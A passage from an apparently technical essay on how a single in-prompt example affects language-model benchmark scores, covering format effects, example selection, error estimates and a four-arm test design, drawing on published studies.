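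Pruning could therefore have caused at least three problems. The model may have lost the ability to find the answer in the passage, stopped writing it in the expected format, or assigned it less probability relative to another answer. The paper's other tests are evidence against the first explanation for most languages, but they do little to distinguish between the other two.

In the multiple-choice version, accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8% after pruning. The options supply the exact wording, so a model would do well here whether it had a style problem or had merely lost confidence. The researchers also drew ten varied outputs for each question, and at least one was right for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after. Ten attempts give the model more chances to find the right answer, but also more chances to phrase it in a way the scorer accepts.

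They tried to test for format by adding a list of possible answers to the prompt and leaving out the correct one. Accuracy was 46.9% with no list and 42.2% with three wrong answers, so seeing the general form of an answer didn't help. But the wrong answers came from other questions, and a list containing a name, a place and a sum of money doesn't show how to write a date. It may also lead the model to choose one of the wrong answers.

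In Bengali, by contrast, one example narrowed the gap by only 2.5 points. When the pruned model's first choice was wrong, ten further attempts produced the right answer only 12% of the time, compared with 59% in Swahili. Pruning may have done lasting damage to the ability itself in Bengali.

A trivial example would help separate the explanations. It could be a one-line Swahili passage about a shop that opened in 1990, followed by a question about the year. If this closed the gap as well as a real item did, style would be the likely cause. A judge that gave partial credit for "the 15th century" would provide a second check.

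### Gains that continued after the format was learned

Some gains remain under this kind of scrutiny. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Unlike one-shot prompting, this changes the model's weights. The problem is to find the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail. Its official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, as the exact value is closer to 12.7.

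The model's score on a set of 500 competition problems roughly doubled. Wang and colleagues checked whether it had only learned to box its answers by tracking how often it did so and having a second language model judge the answers regardless of boxing.

| Training steps | Outputs with a box | Correct, by the usual program | Correct, by the language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
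| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

After step 60, the model used the box slightly less often, yet accuracy rose by another 4.2 points, so learning the format can't explain that gain. The gain is only 21 questions, though, and the final figure is slightly inflated because it comes from step 1,860, the point in training with the best score on this test.

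Stronger evidence comes from a second comparison, in which Wang and colleagues trained the model on the same problem but rewarded any answer that the program could read, whether right or wrong. This raised the score from 36.0% to 65.4%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 72.8%. The two versions used the box about equally often, so something beyond formatting accounts for the difference. Across six mathematics tests, the average was 29.2% when any readable answer was rewarded and 35.0% when only correct answers were.

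The first row of the table shows that about 40% of outputs had no box before training, but the judge found no more correct answers than the usual program did. Unlike Lyu's base models, this one wasn't writing correct answers in places the extractor missed. In one printed case, it repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached an answer. Wang and colleagues describe the early improvement as format fixing, but hardly any of it counts as format gain under the definition based on where answers appear, because the model had started to finish its solutions.

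They also put the sail problem in the prompt without any training and compared it with an example from Qwen's evaluation materials. These are the scores on the same 500 problems.

| Prompt or training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| Sail problem in the prompt | 59.0% | 75.4% |
| First Qwen example in the prompt | 34.6% | 54.0% |
| Four Qwen examples in the prompt | 49.8% | 59.2% |
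| Trained on the sail problem | 72.8% | 79.2% |

Putting the sail problem in the prompt raised the larger model's score by 24 points, compared with 28 from training on it. The Qwen example raised it by only 3 and slightly lowered the smaller model's score. An evaluator who happened to choose the Qwen example would have concluded that one example makes little difference to these models, and would have missed that the larger one was far better at mathematics than it had seemed. The researchers had chosen the sail problem based on its record during an earlier training run, rather than at random.

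We can't tell from these scores why the two examples had such different effects. The sail problem may have been better at getting the model to box its answer, finish its work, or reason usefully. Recording how often each prompt produced a readable answer would distinguish the first possibility from the others.

### Does the example teach the task?

One could object that gains this large mean the example has taught the model the task, so the new score no longer measures what the model could do before seeing it. The objection matters most when researchers compare models with people.

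Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tried to make such a comparison fair by giving people no practice either. Only each person's first question counted as the test. They call this condition contrived, because people in most cognitive science experiments complete practice trials first. They also cite an argument from Andrew Lampinen's 2022 case study of how models and people handle clauses nested recursively inside other clauses. Lampinen argues that a model trained to continue all kinds of text may not answer an exam question, because it could reasonably continue with a blank line for someone else to fill in, or with a joke about the question.

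Training a model to follow instructions makes that less likely, and Webson and colleagues used only models trained this way. They still agree with Lampinen that prompts with examples are probably a better way to find out what a model can do, but they warn that the examples have effects of their own.

In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues asked a student to judge whether one sentence could be a paraphrase of another. After each of 32 questions, they showed the student a "correct" answer for a different task, judging whether the second sentence followed from the first. The student soon worked out this hidden task and switched to it. Another student, who had the same instruction but saw no answers, kept judging paraphrases and scored much lower on the hidden task.

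The answers did teach the first student which question the researchers wanted answered, but not how to tell whether one sentence follows from another, which any fluent reader can do. The objection treats these two kinds of teaching as the same. Showing a model what the task is makes a test of ability fairer, while showing it how to do the task can make the test easier.

One example seldom contains much of the second kind. A single question in Swahili can't teach a model to read Swahili, and a problem about a sail contains no geometry or number theory. An example can still demonstrate a method, as the solved plans did when GPT-4 had to work with misleading names in Blocksworld, or prompt a model to use one it already knows. The objection is therefore stronger for puzzles with a few reusable steps than for broad tests of reading or mathematics.

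The objection that an example can teach the task also weakens some conclusions more than others. Wen and colleagues gave both of their models the same example, so if the example taught the task, both had the chance to learn it. The narrower gap is therefore reasonable evidence about what pruning left intact, but it is poor evidence about how the pruned model would serve a Swahili speaker who asks a question without first supplying a solved one.

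The objection doesn't touch re-scoring at all, because a second extractor can't teach a model anything.

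## How evaluators choose and report the example

An evaluator who decides to show an example still has to pick one, and published evaluations have done this in very different ways.

In *AlexaTM 20B*, Soltan, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested a 20-billion-parameter model from Amazon on summarising news articles. Their one-shot prompt contained one article and its summary from the development set, a part of a benchmark that researchers use for tuning. For translation, they used a benchmark with no training data, so the example again came from the development set. They also tried four translation examples and saw no consistent improvement over one.

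Soltan and colleagues also found that "a dummy example or two" helped the model answer in the right format in tests labelled zero-shot. For instance, before a true-or-false question about a passage, the prompt asked whether the passage was in English and gave the answer, "True". By Brown and colleagues' definition, a prompt that contains a solved question isn't zero-shot. The paper explains the dummy examples in its text but not in its results table, which compares these scores with other models' zero-shot scores from other papers.

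On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, AlexaTM 20B averaged 69.2 and GPT-3 averaged 61.2. But GPT-3's average includes a zero on a test with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. That zero almost certainly reflects a problem with format or scoring. If GPT-3 had scored 50% on that test, its average would have been 67.5, and AlexaTM's lead would have been less than 2 points instead of 8.

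*Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* gives the model a complete worked solution to a training problem, chosen at random from those that match the test problem's topic and difficulty level. The prompt includes this example when the model plans its solution, but has a format instruction instead when the model writes the final answer. The example therefore mainly conveys a method. Every run on the mathematics benchmark included one, so the results can't show how much it helped.

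### Rules in standards and software

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford University. HELM normally uses five examples, sampled to cover the most common answer classes. It uses the same five for every test item, whereas Brown and colleagues drew new ones for each item. This better reflects the situation of someone who has only five labelled examples, but it makes the score depend more on which five are chosen. HELM therefore runs every test three times with different examples, and on some tests the results vary a lot between runs.

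HELM's coverage rule would work badly with a single example. The example would always come from the most common class, so a model that tends to copy the example's answer would be right more often than with an example from any other class.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for ten multiple-choice tests, with five examples for each test. The researchers picked the examples by hand from the training split and published them. They checked each one's quality and balanced the answers to avoid a set with four As and one B.

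"OLMES: A Standard for Language Model Evaluations" argues that a standard is needed because published scores for the same model and test often disagree. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points on a public leaderboard and by 11 points in figures from Meta, which makes both models. Both sources put 25 examples in the prompt. The main difference was that Meta's prompts listed the options and asked for a letter, while the leaderboard compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. A label such as "25-shot" therefore leaves out much of what determines the score.

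*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extends these rules to tests where the model writes out its answer. It uses five examples for most of these tests but only one, with its passage, for AGIEval English, a set of exam questions. In another test, each item already includes earlier questions and answers, so the evaluators rely on those to show the format and add no examples.

Many evaluators leave the choice to software. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program that runs benchmarks, the default number of examples is zero. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, evaluators can draw examples at random, take the first few in a split, or write them by hand. If a task requires examples but doesn't specify a split, the code printed in its *Task Class* tries the training split, then the validation (or development) split, and finally the test set, with a warning that using the test set is "not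 recommended". The code draws examples separately for each test item.

The program can also present the examples as earlier exchanges or put everything in one user message. This setting is easy to overlook, but Qwen3-32B did far better in the six-prompt mathematics sweep when the example was presented as an earlier exchange. Lighteval, a similar program, also looks for examples first in the training split and then in the validation split, according to Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation*.

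### What can go wrong with a training item

Taking the example from the training split avoids revealing test answers, but both splits usually come from the same source. If the benchmark's makers generated many items from one template, a solved training item may reveal a method that also works on test items. The evidence is mostly indirect. One solved plan helped GPT-4 with the misleadingly named Blocksworld problems, which all share the same few actions. Long and colleagues found that examples similar to the test item helped most, partly because they often had the same label. Neither result separates the effect of a shared template from ordinary learning of the task. A direct test would compare training examples with newly written ones in the same format.

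A mistake in the example is more serious than a mistake in a test item, because it appears in every prompt. Wrong labels did little harm in some of Min and colleagues' tests, though Yoo and colleagues found large effects on particular datasets. In a related experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate later turns became, even though the researchers didn't count earlier mistakes against later steps. Recent reasoning models didn't show this effect.

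An error in the example's layout may lower scores more than an error in its facts. If the Ana and Ben record had a stray bar at the end, a model that copied the layout perfectly would score zero on the whole test. Kurt got a much higher score after correcting a two-name example for four-name puzzles, which suggests that a faulty example can lower scores substantially, although the software changed too.

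A correct example may still be atypical, and the best evidence of this comes from comparing it with another example. Changing the example raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on small Logistics problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on competition mathematics by more than 20 points each. An evaluator who had tried only one example would not have known this.

Overlap between the example and the test set usually has little effect on the score. A fixed example that also occurs once among 500 test items can raise the score by at most 0.2 points through that item. In lm-evaluation-harness, which can automatically fall back to drawing examples from the test set, an item could apparently serve as its own example. The code passes the current test item to the sampler, presumably so that the sampler can leave it out, only when the example split and test split have the same name in the task's settings, and in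 the fallback the example split has no name. With one random draw per item, an item would be its own example about once in the whole test. Searching for the training item most similar to each test item is much riskier, because the search will find every duplicate.

The last risk is that some models were already trained on the split that the example comes from. They may produce the right format without an example, so including one helps other models more. Bean and colleagues note that models score significantly lower on newly written problems similar to GSM8K's, which probably means that some GSM8K material was in their training data. That doesn't show whether the training split in particular helped them with formatting. SWE-Llama is a clearer case. Its developers fine-tuned it on SWE-bench's training split, and it wrote usable patches slightly more often than Claude 2 but solved fewer issues.

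How often an item appears in a model's training data probably matters as well. Soltan and colleagues tested whether their model could continue passages from its training data word for word. It did so for about 2% of passages that occurred twice and about 16% of those that occurred 50 times. Popular benchmark problems appear on many web pages, so removing one copy from the training data may not be enough.

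### Picking the example that scores best

An evaluator can try several examples and keep the best one to avoid a bad choice, but choosing on the test items inflates the reported score, because the chosen example scored highest partly by luck.

Suppose ten examples are equally good, and the evaluator tries each on 100 items that the model gets right 60% of the time. Each score has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 4.9 points. The highest of ten independent scores would be about 7.5 points above the true value on average. The inflation is smaller if all ten runs use the same items, since a hard set lowers every score, but it doesn't disappear. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues used the right answers to choose a new example for each question.

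Choosing the example on development items and then running the test once removes this inflation but leaves another problem, which Perez, Kiela and Cho described in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). If an evaluator uses 500 labelled items to find the best example, the prompt contains one example but the result depends on all 500. Someone with only a few labelled items couldn't reproduce that result. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the few examples available, those prompts did little better than prompts chosen at random.

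Evaluators can use a large development set to choose the example when they are testing what a model can do with a good prompt, but not when they are claiming that one example is enough. Comparisons between models can also become unfair if the evaluator searches for an example that suits one model and then gives it to all of them. A report should therefore include the example, the number of candidates, the items used to compare them and the models used in the search.

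### What the 2025 review found

*Measuring what Matters*, a review by Bean and colleagues, shows how common these problems are in benchmarks. The search began with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword filtering reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

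The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, including what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from and how the scoring worked. One expert coded each paper, and another mapped the answers to a fixed list of options. For 46 papers, two people did the full review. Their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

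About 21% of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON for at least some answers. Many more, 81%, used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 41% used only exact matching. An example could therefore affect scores on many benchmarks whose answers look simple. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skill separately, allowing retries, and measuring how the required format affects performance. This last recommendation implies comparing prompts, but they leave the design of the comparison to the evaluator. They also tell benchmark makers to check automatic extractors, including those that are language models, for accuracy, consistency and bias. Their published figures don't show how many benchmarks include an example in the prompt or how benchmark makers chose it.

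### How much error one example adds

The usual error estimate for a benchmark score covers only the choice of test items. Suppose a model gets 60% right on 500 items, and its true score differs between examples with a standard deviation of 4 points. Both figures are assumptions, and the second would have to come from trying several examples. Since the two sources of error are independent, their squares add:

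```
items only:     √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points
one example:    √(2.2² + 4²)       = 4.6 points
five examples:  √(2.2² + 4² / 5)   = 2.8 points
```

With one example, the real error is about twice the usual estimate. Adding test items hardly helps, because even 5,000 items would reduce the total error only to 4.1 points. Gu and colleagues test only 1,000 items from larger datasets for a similar reason. They expect prompt formatting and other choices to cause more variation than the extra items would remove.

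An evaluator can get the figure for five examples without five full runs by dividing the 500 items at random into five groups of 100 and using a different example for each group. By the same formula, the error is still about 2.8 points, with 500 outputs instead of 2,500. Using a separate random example for every item lowers the error to about 2.2 points.

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reached a similar conclusion using HELM's data. HELM ran all three of its example sets on every item. Spreading the sets across different items gave more reliable comparisons for the same number of outputs, and the study found it could cut more than half the computation without reducing reliability.

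Five shared examples still have an advantage over a new one for each item. The evaluator can publish all five prompts and report the score for each, so readers can see whether one example caused a sharp drop in the score. With 100 items per group, each score has an error of about 4.9 points, so readers could detect only a large difference.

### One example for two models

Evaluators often give every model the same example so that any effect cancels out. This works only if the example changes all the scores by the same amount. Let σA and σB be the standard deviations of the two models' scores across examples, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The example's contribution to the error in the difference is

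```
√(σA² + σB² − 2 × ρ × σA × σB)
```

If both standard deviations are 4 points, this is zero when ρ is 1 and 4.0 points when ρ is 0.5. It is 5.7 points when the models react independently, in which case sharing the example doesn't reduce the error.

Changing the example may affect closely related models similarly. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Qwen example with the sail problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 24.4 points and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 21.4, so the larger model's lead fell only from 19.4 points to 16.4.

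Giving two models the same example can change which one scores higher. In Dwivedi and Soni's news test, Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3.1 8B by 38 points without an example and trailed it by 11 with one. The answer extractor may have caused some of that reversal, but an extractor that treats two models differently is also a reason why the effect of a shared example doesn't cancel out. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the models under several examples and seeing how much the difference between them varies.

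### A test with four arms

An evaluator can find out what an example contributes by running the same items with four prompts: neither an instruction nor an example, the instruction only, the example only, and both. This table uses invented results for the event records, where *r* is again the readable rate and *a* is the accuracy among readable outputs.

| Prompt | r | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
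| Neither | 0.00 | unknown | 0% |
| Instruction only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 42% |
| Example only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 54% |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.61 | 60% |

The example adds 54 points when there is no instruction and 18 when there is one. Both figures are correct, but the 18-point gain is the useful one for an evaluator who already has a decent instruction. An evaluator who compares only "neither" with "both" would credit the example with all 60 points.

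The empty prompt reveals little about ability, since nobody can guess that an event record needs vertical bars. It is there to show what the model does by default. An evaluator with a small budget could drop it when the format is arbitrary but should keep it when the format is familiar. GPT-4, for example, wrote well-formed meaning graphs when the prompt only named the notation.

A fifth arm can replace the real example with a content-free one, as the "1+1" question did in the mathematics sweep. For event records, the sentence could be "Tim slept" and the record `sleep | Tim | - | -`. If this helps as much as a real training item, the benefit probably comes from showing the layout. If the real item helps more, it may have shown a convention, such as how to write a date, or a way to solve the task. The evaluator could then add that convention to the instruction and see whether the difference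 disappears.

Running every arm on the same items makes small effects easier to detect. If adding the example corrects 50 of 500 answers and spoils 20, the score rises by 6 points with an error of about 1.7 points, compared with about 3.1 if the two runs are treated as unrelated samples. The 1.7-point error applies only to the example tested, so the evaluator still has to repeat the two arms that contain it, using other examples. Dividing the items among five examples keeps the total for the four arms at 2,000 outputs, while running all five examples on every item would take 6,000.

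Evaluators should report each arm's readable rate beside its accuracy. Sinha and colleagues did this for their main running-total experiments. They counted an output as a format failure if it had no answer tags, or if the tags contained anything other than a whole number. The failure rate was generally around 0.1, but it was higher for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" inside the tags. A looser extractor could have read the 90, but the researchers had forbidden any working and deliberately counted this as an error. Reports should describe such failures as well as count them, because this makes the readable rate easier to interpret.

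Their prompts also show why "both" can be hard to interpret. In a related test on multiplying matrices, the instruction asks for exactly four numbers inside the tags, but two of the three examples show several sets of four, separated by vertical bars. Without reasoning first, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. They did much better when they could reason, so the contradiction probably wasn't the main obstacle. However, the paper doesn't report readable rates for this test.

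When an example and an instruction conflict, the model may follow the example. In the running-total test, Sinha and colleagues told some models to think step by step, but the models stopped after a few turns because they imitated earlier answers in the conversation that showed no reasoning. To keep the models reasoning, the researchers had to leave the earlier reasoning in the conversation history. If "both" scores lower than "instruction only", such a conflict is one of the first things to look for.

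### Training every model on the task first

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt propose a different remedy in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They argue that some models do better on a benchmark because their developers trained them on similar tasks. To make the comparison fairer, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it. This removed much of the advantage that newer models had over older ones trained with similar computing power.

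Soltan and colleagues' results suggest how much this kind of preparation can change a comparison. They tested AlexaTM 20B both with one example and after fine-tuning, and took scores for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from an earlier paper. The scores below measure how many pairs of neighbouring words the output shares with a human-written text.

| Task | PaLM, one example | AlexaTM, one example | PaLM, fine-tuned | AlexaTM, fine-tuned |
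|---|---|---|---|---|
| German news summaries | 12.8 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| Spanish news summaries | 3.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| English news summaries | 12.2 | 11.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 35.2 | 21.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Sentences from lists of facts | 44.4 | 20.0 | 49.3 | 49.0 |

With one example, AlexaTM scored almost 16 points higher than PaLM on German summaries and 24 points lower on writing sentences from lists of facts. After fine-tuning, both gaps were less than 1 point. The researchers took PaLM's one-shot results on summaries as a sign of an inherent weakness in its type of model. That is hard to accept for German, since fine-tuning removed most of the gap.

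This still doesn't prove that the one-shot gaps came from format. Fine-tuning could have taught the weaker model to write better summaries, as well as what length and style the benchmark expected. Fine-tuning also left some differences between the models. AlexaTM's lead on Spanish summaries stayed at 1.6 points, and on English ones it went from slightly behind to 3 points ahead.

Training the models equally shows how well each can do after practice, while the four-arm test shows how a model responds to a prompt without that practice. The first result would be more useful to someone choosing a base model to train further, and the second to a company that plans to use a finished model through a chat interface.

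Fine-tuning also requires much more than the four-arm test. It needs access to the weights or a developer's training service, enough labelled data and a separate training run for each model. The evaluator has to choose settings such as the number of training steps, and these may suit one model better than another. A fine-tuned model may still get the format wrong, as many of SWE-Llama's patches failed to apply. The four-arm test needs only a few examples and works on closed models, but it can't remove an advantage that a model gained from earlier training on the task.
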